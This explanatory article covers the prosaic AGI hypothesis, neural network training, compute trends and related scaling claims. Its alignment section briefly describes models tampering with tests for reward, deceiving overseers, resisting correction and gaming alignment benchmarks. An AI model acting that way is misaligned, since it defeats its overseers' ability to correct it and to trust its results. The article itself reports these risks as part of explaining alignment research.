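# The prosaic AGI hypothesis: could existing deep learning methods reach general AI?

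## Deep learning, general AI and alignment in brief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Researchers disagree about how far off it is and whether anyone yet knows how to build it. The prosaic AGI hypothesis, named by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in November 2016, is the idea that the kinds of machine-learning techniques we already have could be enough to build AGI, without new insight into how intelligence works. In practice, those techniques are deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was used to build ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

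### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers, which might encode a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, into output numbers. It is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear step to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. This step lets a big enough network approximate almost any function, whereas a stack of layers without it would be no more powerful than a single layer. The weights determine which function the network computes, and they start out random, so a new network's output is noise.

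Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss: a single number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight it finds the slope, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

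A toy network has one weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is −16, so increasing *w* reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. After a few more rounds, *w* settles at 3, where the error is zero.

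A modern language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, but the rule is much the same. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, and the computer repeats the cycle many times on fresh batches of examples. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the loss, but training sets the weights. Engineers can print out every weight, but they cannot tell what the network has learned to do by reading them.

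### Predicting text and earning reward

Two kinds of training signal recur in the debate over prosaic AGI, and the first comes from predicting text. The developer cuts a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds the network a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average over many tokens is the pre-training loss, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

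Text is about the world, so predicting the next token well often takes more than a feel for phrasing. A network that puts a high probability on 408 after "17 × 24 =" has either memorised the product or learned some way of computing it, and there are too many possible products to memorise them all. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, writes that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data, though from afar they may look like a collection of techniques aimed at separate abilities.

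The other signal is reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes an attempt and receives a score rather than the right output. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second network trained to imitate human ratings. Training on either signal adjusts the weights by following slopes, but the feedback comes from different sources. A practical weakness of RL is that a model that never succeeds gives the procedure nothing to reinforce. For example, a network with random weights would produce gibberish for longer than anyone could wait before it happened to write a working program.

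That is one reason why developers combine the two in a fixed order. Pre-training, the first and broadest phase, teaches the network to predict text and gives it wide but unfocused competence. RL follows as the main part of post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

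When people use the model, it can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. This uses more computation on harder questions, and RL makes the chains productive. The model can also call tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file system. A program feeds the result of each call back to the model as more text, and the model continues from there. A text predictor that runs in this loop for hours is working as an agent.

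How much each phase contributes has changed over the years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's published losses that nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, because GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. Pre-training progress then picked up again, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. "Known methods" is therefore a changing mix, and overall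 progress need not slow when progress in one part does.

### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pre-training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction and about four more when backpropagation works out the slopes. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

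A matching figure for 2026 is harder to find because companies mostly keep it secret. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have an estimate at all. The best recent number is an upper bound from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

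A Claude model at that ceiling would have used about 300 times the compute of GPT-3. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP would keep some 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about four months. The largest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

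Raw compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's finding that extra post-training brought better returns. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. McCandlish likewise credits algorithms with much of Anthropic's recent progress. Evaluating the hypothesis therefore requires deciding whether a long run of small improvements counts as "known methods".

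### AGI and transformative AI

The definition of AGI given at the start, AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level, is one of several. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, collects the main ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Some forecasters set the bar at the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task, which is much harder than matching a typical worker. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025 to score AI on the ten broad abilities that psychologists use to describe human cognition. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived, or soon will, simply because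 they define it differently.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 by its consequences, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Under this definition, it need not be general or resemble a human mind.

A system could meet one definition but not the other. Suppose a company finishes a model in 2030 that can do most cognitive work as well as people can, but it is expensive to run, regulators keep it out of medicine and law, and most firms take fifteen years to reorganise around it. The model is AGI from the start, but it is not transformative until about 2045, because until then economic growth and employment look much as they would have without it. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on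 labour until 2045 may both be right. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when society begins to change measurably.

Long gaps have some historical precedent. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster, though (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. The prosaic AGI hypothesis is about how people could build AGI, so someone can accept it and still expect very little upheaval.

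### Alignment

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations they did not foresee and when nobody is checking. This is separate from making it capable. A model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to write correct programs or to tamper with the tests, and RL reinforces whichever it happens to do because both raise the score. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems, which could deceive their overseers or resist correction. It is hard to check for, because models with different aims can all behave well when tested, and nobody can simply read a model's aims from its weights. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does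 well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down RL training to improve safety after a run of misalignment incidents.

If AGI comes from known methods, researchers can study these failures now in systems of the same general kind. Some of that work may not apply if AGI comes from something else.

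### The open question in December 2026

AI systems can now do much that looked distant when Christiano wrote. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The score was a record, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) observe in *The Epoch Brief* that it was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Genewein and colleagues list other results from this year, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of runs and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building AI.

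All of these systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, first on text and then on reward. Genewein and colleagues think the current pace might hold at least until the end of the decade, but that the current approach might also reach its natural limits by then, and they do not claim to know which will happen. The disagreement is about what remains to be done to reach AGI. It may take only more of the same, with larger training runs, better data, more RL and a steady supply of small refinements. It may also require something undiscovered that refining current methods will not produce.

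## What "prosaic AGI" means

Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, introduced the term on 19 November 2016 in the blog post *Prosaic AI alignment*. Most of the post argues for starting alignment work early, and the definition takes only a few lines. Christiano (2018) republished the post as part of his problem statement in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts on one approach to alignment.

### The definition

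Christiano wrote that prosaic AGI "can replicate human behavior but doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works, and that it would not reveal any "unknown unknowns". Replicating human behaviour is a vaguer standard than doing most cognitive work at human level, but later in the post he refers to "broadly human level AGI", which is close to the second standard.

The techniques have to be of a kind that researchers already know. Christiano thought a large neural network could plausibly reproduce "fast" human cognition, the judgements people make in a moment without working anything out. Connecting the network to simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory might give an architecture capable of human-level thought. He thought some variant of reinforcement learning (RL) could plausibly train it. He expected a mixture of model-based RL, in which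 the system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan; imitation learning, in which it copies a demonstrator; and hierarchical RL, which splits a long task into shorter ones.

He also offered a practical test. He thought researchers could already write down some code and say "maybe this would do superhuman RL" if they gave it enough computing power and tuned its settings for long enough. They did not have to know which code would work.

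A prosaic AGI could still contain many inventions that nobody had made in 2016. Christiano expected developers to fill in "a whole bunch of extra details" and find out which approach worked. He named several of these details, including model architectures, optimisation strategies, tricks for making noisy training signals more reliable, and auxiliary objectives (extra targets that help a network learn).

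The condition that rules out qualitatively new ideas is harder to apply, because Christiano gave no way to tell a new idea from a large improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, ten years of small changes would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000. Each change might be minor, but the final system could still work quite differently from the original.

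An unknown unknown is something that nobody has thought to ask about. How large a network has to be is a known unknown, because researchers can state the question and run experiments on it. This condition overlaps with the ban on new ideas, but an advance could meet one and violate the other. For example, researchers already know that today's models are poor at forming long-term memories, so a fix would not come from an unknown unknown, but it might still take a new idea.

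### Treating the AI as a black box

Christiano soon began using a second, looser standard. The January 2017 slides *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) sketch a program that begins by importing RL from a package called "capabilities", much as a programmer loads software that somebody else wrote. The alignment researcher's job is to build an aligned counterpart to whatever AI the capabilities researchers can build. The counterpart should be nearly as efficient as the original and stay aligned "as the ingredients improve".

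In an October 2018 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours (2018), host Robert Wiblin asked Christiano how much an architecture could change before it stopped being current machine learning. Christiano replied that an alignment researcher can treat the system as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs, and adjusts to do better when someone specifies how good those outputs were. An alignment researcher could therefore carry on as before even if a machine-learning researcher might find a future system very different from anything people were building in 2018.

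This makes sense for his purpose, which was to choose research that would stay useful, but it is a very permissive definition of "known methods". A box that ran on a profound discovery about intelligence would qualify as long as people could still train it by scoring its outputs. Someone who says prosaic AGI is likely should therefore say whether they mean AGI without a new idea or AGI that fits the black box, since the second is much easier to satisfy.

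### How much Christiano claimed

The post makes claims of three different strengths, and people who cite it sometimes confuse them. The weakest is that prosaic AGI is conceivable. Christiano saw no convincing argument against it and thought learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years.

He then estimated "a reasonable chance (>10%)" that people will build prosaic AGI, without giving a date or an upper limit. That chance is enough to justify research on the possibility, but someone who thought there was an 85 percent chance that AGI needs a new idea could still agree with the estimate.

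If prosaic AGI is possible, Christiano thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within the next 10 to 20 years, which means by some point between November 2026 and November 2036. He didn't say how likely it is that prosaic AGI is possible or how big a chance counts as significant, so a reader has to supply both numbers to get a forecast. The near end of his range passed only last month, so it is too early to mark the claim wrong.

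In the 80,000 Hours interview, he was more confident about a different claim, that existing techniques would produce general intelligence if they had enough compute. His rough comparison with evolution suggested that this would mean scaling up the experiments of the day by about 20 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10²⁰. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold, a little over three orders of magnitude, from GPT-3 to the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The hypothesis is only interesting if the compute is affordable, since otherwise nobody could use the method to build AGI.

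### The 1990 thought experiment

To support his 10 percent estimate, Christiano imagined asking someone in 1990 to describe concretely how AGI might work. He thought they could easily have put 10 to 20 percent of their probability on the cluster of possibilities he called prosaic AGI in 2016. If they were asked instead what *prosaic* AGI would look like, meaning AGI built without ideas beyond those of 1990, he thought they might have given that cluster 20 to 40 percent.

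The second figure is higher because its question excludes every route that depends on a future discovery. If everything in the cluster counted as known in 1990, the two figures also imply a chance that AGI would be prosaic by 1990 standards, which Christiano did not state. That chance is the first figure divided by the second. Pairing the low ends (10 and 20 percent) or the high ends (20 and 40 percent) gives 50 percent. The full ranges allow anything from 25 to 100 percent, but even 25 percent is well above 10 percent.

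The exercise shows that an informed person in 1990 could already have named neural networks trained by gradient descent or reward as a candidate for AGI, so they were not just a passing enthusiasm of 2016. But the word "known" covers many methods, and a researcher who was sure that AGI would come from existing methods could still have bet on the wrong ones. The imaginary respondent gives 60 to 80 percent to other kinds of prosaic AGI. An obvious rival in 1990 was the expert system, a program that reasons from a large store of hand-written rules and facts.

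This is weak evidence, because Christiano made up both the respondent and the answers, knowing which methods had since done well. He was more careful in the interview, where he called hindsight "complicated and hazardous". He was comfortable saying that current techniques would have taken up more than 10 percent of a 1990 researcher's field of view, but he did not know whether the right number was 10 percent or a third, and he said he would defer to people working in the field at the time.

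### Which methods count as existing?

"Existing methods" has no definite meaning without a date. If the date keeps moving forward, the hypothesis is true by definition, because all the methods used to build the first AGI will exist just before a company finishes it. Christiano's claim was about the methods of November 2016. Someone who says in December 2026 that existing methods are enough is making a weaker claim, because those methods include ten more years of inventions.

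Four cases, two of which have already happened, show how much whether an approach counts as prosaic depends on the date chosen and on how large an idea must be to count as new.

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Researchers at Google published it in June 2017, seven months after Christiano's post. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process a passage one token at a time and compress everything so far into a fixed-size summary. For each token, a transformer instead scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. During training it can do this for every position in parallel, which suits modern chips.

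The change from recurrent networks to transformers mattered a great deal in practice. Recurrent networks were notoriously bad at staying coherent over long sequences, as The Next Web noted, while transformers such as GPT-3 could write whole articles. But the attention mechanism that transformers use was on Christiano's list of ingredients, translation systems had used it since 2014, and he had left architectures open. The transformer is therefore prosaic if the standard is "neural networks with attention", but not if it is the particular architectures people were using in 2016.

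RL on chains of reasoning, which reinforces the chains that end in a right answer, arrived in products in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Someone in 2016 could have written the training code with a recurrent network in place of the transformer. The training would almost certainly have failed, because a model that weak would never have earned a reward, but Christiano's practical test allows for a lot more computing power. However, one could say that using text as a scratchpad for thought is an insight into how deliberate reasoning works. Before these models, popular machine-learning methods seemed to lack the ability to combine immediate actions and long-term plans in one train of thought. Reasoning models now do at least some of that with already familiar parts.

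The other two cases are hypothetical. One is a module that keeps learning after deployment, so that a model that spends six months in an accounts department gets better at that department's work. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, and the model retains what it picks up during a conversation only while the text stays in its context or in a file it can reread. One way to build the module is to keep running gradient descent on each day's work. This technique is old, as is the problem that new training tends to overwrite what the network already knew. The module would be prosaic if many small fixes solved that problem, but not if the solution depended on a new principle for deciding what to remember, even if the code were only fifty lines long.

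This module could also fail the black-box test even if it contained no new idea. Christiano's box improves because somebody specifies how good its outputs are, but a model that updated itself from whatever it read while working would be learning things that nobody had scored.

Finally, suppose neuroscientists work out the rule that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses to strengthen and weaken its connections, and engineers copy it. If the rule were a rough form of gradient descent, it would be one more optimisation strategy, and Christiano left those open. But if it let a network learn from a thousandth of the data, for reasons nobody had guessed, it would be a new idea about how intelligence works.

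The same difficulty comes up for whole designs. *My AGI Threat Model* predicts that AGI will be a model-based RL agent and says that human intelligence works in more or less the same way. It calls this design "a natural extension" of systems that researchers are already building, such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to predict the results of its moves in games and to plan with those predictions. The parts of such an agent are familiar, since predictive learning, RL and explicit planning are all in use, but nobody has built an architecture that connects all the parts as they are connected in a brain.

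| Case | Exact methods of November 2016 | Exact methods of December 2026 | Kinds of method known in 2016 | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| RL on chains of reasoning | No | Yes | Probably | Passes |
| Module that learns after deployment | No | Partly | Depends on how it avoids overwriting old knowledge | Passes only if people still score what it learns from |
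| Learning rule copied from the cortex | No | No | Only if it resembles a known rule | Passes if people can still choose the objective |

The hypothesis would already be false under the first column, since the leading models of 2026 rely on both the transformer and RL on chains of reasoning. That column is also not what Christiano meant. The column for kinds of method is closest to his wording. It can be applied clearly to the past but poorly to the future, because people can judge how big an idea is only after seeing it.

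AI research by AI complicates the definition further. Suppose a language model discovers a new principle of learning in 2027 and a company builds AGI on it. Known methods would have led to AGI, but the AGI itself would not be prosaic by the standards of 2016 or 2026.

### What he expected RL to do

Christiano thought that a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from RL, because extending other frameworks beyond human performance would require new ideas. A system that learns by copying people has no obvious way to get much better than they are, whereas an RL system can keep increasing its reward. His list of ingredients also included imitation, but in a smaller role. In the 2017 slides, it is one way a human expert might train the first, weak agent.

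Developers ended up giving imitation a much bigger role. GPT-3 got its abilities from predicting text, which amounts to imitating the people who wrote it, and RL came afterwards. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment may be hard, says today's language models are competent largely because of imitative learning. Its author calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and considers it quite unlike anything in human brains, but expects future AI to be based on RL after all.

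By 2023 other researchers were predicting a combination of pretraining and RL. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) describes near-term AGI as an extremely large model trained first on huge amounts of unlabelled text, images and other data, and then with RL on a very wide set of tasks. Companies now train their models much like this, and RL plays a much bigger part than it did in the days of GPT-3.

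Christiano was wrong about the source of models' broad competence, but more accurate about what would take them beyond it. His prediction was about superhuman systems, and developers turned to reinforcement learning when they wanted models to solve harder problems than imitation had taught them to solve.

The error also shows that Christiano's definition leaves unclear whether a discovery about what an old method can do counts as a qualitatively new idea about intelligence. Neural networks that predict text existed well before 2016, but people did not know how much a single predictor would learn about everything else if it had enough text. If that discovery counts as a new idea, today's language models already fall outside prosaic AI. The more natural reading includes them, because Christiano expected to find out along the way which of the known approaches worked.

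### How the word drifted

In ordinary English "prosaic" means matter-of-fact or unimaginative, and over time that sense has influenced the technical one. Christiano applied the word to the ideas behind an AGI. Others came to use "prosaic alignment" for practical, experimental work on existing models, and sometimes for work with modest aims. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* is an example of the practical sense. Its author had come to believe that aligning agents like current language models was "fairly straightforward" and that standard research had a good chance of achieving it within ten years.

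Prosaic alignment originally included aligning superintelligence, though some readers have taken it to mean the part of the field that would remain if superintelligence never arrived. Christiano wrote of "prosaic superhuman AGI", and in the 80,000 Hours interview he described a training scheme that he hoped would work all the way up to superintelligence. If a distant descendant of GPT-3 became far more capable than any human through larger training runs and more RL, it would still be prosaic.

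Calling an AI "prosaic" also does not imply that it would be easy to align. When Christiano imagined a world in which powerful RL systems ran profit-maximising organisations that neither their owners nor the law could control, he wrote that he felt "pessimistic about human prospects".

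## The scaling hypothesis, the bitter lesson and other claims often confused with it

Another common mistake is to treat prosaic AGI as the claim that scaling is enough. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* quotes Christiano's definition, then restates it as the assumption that the techniques already in use are sufficient for AGI "if scaled far enough". This leaves out the familiar kinds of mechanisms that Christiano expected developers to add. The restatement is closer to the scaling hypothesis, a stronger claim that came from other people.

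People often confuse the prosaic AGI hypothesis with three other claims from roughly the same period: Dario Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute", Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" and the scaling hypothesis as Gwern Branwen set it out in 2020. They overlap, but a person can accept one and reject the others, as Sutton does.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" while he was at OpenAI. He described it from memory in *Dario Amodei* (2026), when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the scaling hypothesis means now. He dates the idea to 2017, and says he wrote the document just after OpenAI's first GPT model came out, which would date the document to mid-2018.

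The gist is that clever new techniques don't matter very much and a few inputs do. He thinks he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, including how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can "scale to the moon", so that the model can keep improving at it
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range so that training doesn't break down

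Despite the name, only one of the seven is raw compute. Amodei also stresses breadth of data. He recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 started to, which he attributes to the much wider range of web pages that OpenAI collected by following links from Reddit. When he gave a model a list of house prices and floor areas, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. He thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, as companies move from training on maths contests to training on many kinds of work.

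The document was not specifically about language models. Predicting text and pursuing a goal through RL are both objectives that scale. At the time, researchers were also scaling up RL on games such as Go and Dota.

As Amodei describes it, the hypothesis is about what drives progress and leaves open how far progress goes. His confidence has grown considerably while the hypothesis has stayed the same. In 2019 he thought the odds were about even, and by February 2026 he saw a 90 percent chance of getting what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

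### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Within a single project the available computation is roughly fixed, so adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available. Search and learning can use it, while hand-built knowledge tends to plateau and get in the way.

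Sutton's examples come from four fields. In 1997, a computer using deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, whereas modern networks have little built in beyond convolution (applying the same small filter across an image) and a few invariances.

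Sutton therefore does not oppose all design. An AI safety textbook by CeSIA makes the same point about the transformer, which contains no facts about language but provides a general way of learning patterns. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says people do need "fancy algorithms", provided the algorithms scale with computation.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to computation, and the "hard" reading is that "scale is all you need". Sutton's examples support only the soft reading. They compare two research strategies, and the method that eventually wins could be one nobody has found yet. Someone could therefore agree with the whole essay and still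 think no existing method will lead to AGI.

Amodei told Patel that his hypothesis and Sutton's are "basically the same". That seems to overstate the similarity. Both men think researchers overrate cleverness, but two of Amodei's seven factors are about data, and GPT-2's data was text written by people. Rogers argues that this makes language a poor fit for Sutton's analogy with games. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, while a language model depends on people for new facts and new patterns of language.

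Sutton is less sure than many researchers that language models are the bitter lesson's great success. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls Sutton's essay something of a "biblical text" among these researchers, who ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled" before deciding whether to pursue it. In September 2025 Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. If that happens, language models will be another case, like hand-tuned chess programs, of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. He told Sequoia that they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because learning from the internet let them scale enormously but the internet is finite. He estimated that fluent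 language use is about a quarter of intelligence.

In 2026 Sutton co-founded a startup, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning while they work. He wrote in the announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that deep learning methods need "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". Sutton, who wrote the bitter lesson, is therefore directly denying the prosaic AGI hypothesis. It is less clear how new the ideas have to be. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* reports that one of the lab's first algorithms updates one of his old ones, so Christiano might well have counted some of this work as prosaic.

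### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes two versions of the idea.

The strong version of the scaling hypothesis applies once researchers have an architecture that scales and that they can use fairly uniformly, as seems to be true of attention and convolution. On this view, they can then simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Gwern compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

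In the weak version, researchers still have to find the right algorithms, in effect rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. They have to invent and tune each module before it can benefit from scale. Getting to the level of a rat would be most of the work, and a human-level system would be more of the same. Gwern attributed the weak version to DeepMind and the strong one to OpenAI, based on what the two companies were working on. In public, OpenAI had been more cautious, observing in its 2018 analysis of training compute that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas and often complemented better algorithms.

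The obvious objection to the strong version is that a huge network could just memorise its training data. Gwern replies that a large network contains a vast number of small sub-models, each a possible way of fitting the data. Many of them overfit, but in different ways, so their errors tend to average out and leave a preference for simple solutions. He also calls networks "lazy", because sub-models that memorise examples or pick up on superficial features are the quickest to learn. With a small or repetitive dataset, training therefore ends before anything better has developed.

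The more varied the training data, the more space a network needs to memorise it. For addition, Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so at that size a lookup table is no worse than the general method. With numbers up to 9,999 there are 100 million, and the table would need at least a thousand times as much space as the method, which hardly has to grow at all. Sub-models that memorise do well early in training and then fall behind, and eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that does arithmetic. Gwern thinks the same pressure applies to learning whole tasks, because a network trained on thousands of slightly different tasks needs less space to learn how to pick up a task from a few examples than to learn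 each one separately.

In one video game result he cites, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. This fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, and he presents it as a suggestion about a heavily debated question. The mechanism also needs many examples, and he concedes that rare problems may offer too few to do better than memorising the answers.

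Sutton and Gwern disagree most clearly about continual learning, or learning on the job. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that it would "just happen naturally" if developers kept training large models on new data as it arrived. In a 2025 note he added that scaling research still strongly supported this but nobody was using it in practice. Sutton thinks continual learning needs different learning algorithms. A large model that kept learning for months through ordinary training alone, without losing old skills, would be good evidence for Gwern's view.

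Even Gwern no longer seems to think that making language models larger is enough. Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* describes a long essay Gwern has since written on why these models lack truly flexible, human-like intelligence and how developers might train ones that have it. Someone who wants to change how language models are trained can still believe in prosaic AGI, but has moved away from the idea that scale alone will suffice.

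### Which claim implies which

The strong scaling hypothesis implies that prosaic AGI is possible, as long as a suitable architecture already exists and the required scale is within reach. But the possibility of prosaic AGI does not imply the strong scaling hypothesis. Suppose a company builds AGI from a transformer, a separate memory store, a dozen RL objectives and several hundred small fixes, and that no amount of compute would have made the model general without the fixes. The AGI is prosaic because all its parts are of a known kind, but the strong scaling hypothesis is false.

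| Claim | If true, is prosaic AGI possible? | If true, is scale alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling hypothesis | Yes, given an existing architecture and attainable scale | Yes |
| Weak scaling hypothesis | Only if the missing modules need no new ideas | No |
| Big Blob of Compute | Only if progress continues all the way to human level | No, because the data and objective matter too |
| Bitter lesson | Not necessarily | No |
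| Prosaic AGI is possible | Yes, by definition | Not necessarily |

The prosaic AGI hypothesis doesn't imply the bitter lesson either. If language models trained on human writing became AGI and no system that learned from experience ever overtook them, Christiano's hypothesis would be correct, but the result would be a counterexample to Sutton's bitter lesson.

### Three questions about compute

People who argue over whether known methods are "enough" often have different amounts of compute in mind.

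With unlimited compute, existing deep learning methods could almost certainly reach general AI, but that tells us very little. Theorists already have AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by considering every program that could account for its observations. Gwern mentions it as one of several algorithms that solve AI on paper but need computers bigger than the universe. He was slow to believe that predicting text would lead to intelligence for the same reason. A perfect predictor would have to understand a great deal, but training one might take more text than exists, or networks 100 orders of magnitude larger.

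The more useful question is whether known methods can reach AGI with affordable compute, and the answer depends partly on how much people are willing to spend. Gwern estimated that scaling up GPT-3 a hundredfold would cost no more than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project, but many researchers in 2020 still thought spending that much was absurd. He also quotes Edward Teller's story about the physicist Niels Bohr, who said in 1939 that nobody could separate the rare form of uranium without turning the country into a gigantic factory. When Bohr later came to Los Alamos, he told Teller that they had done just that.

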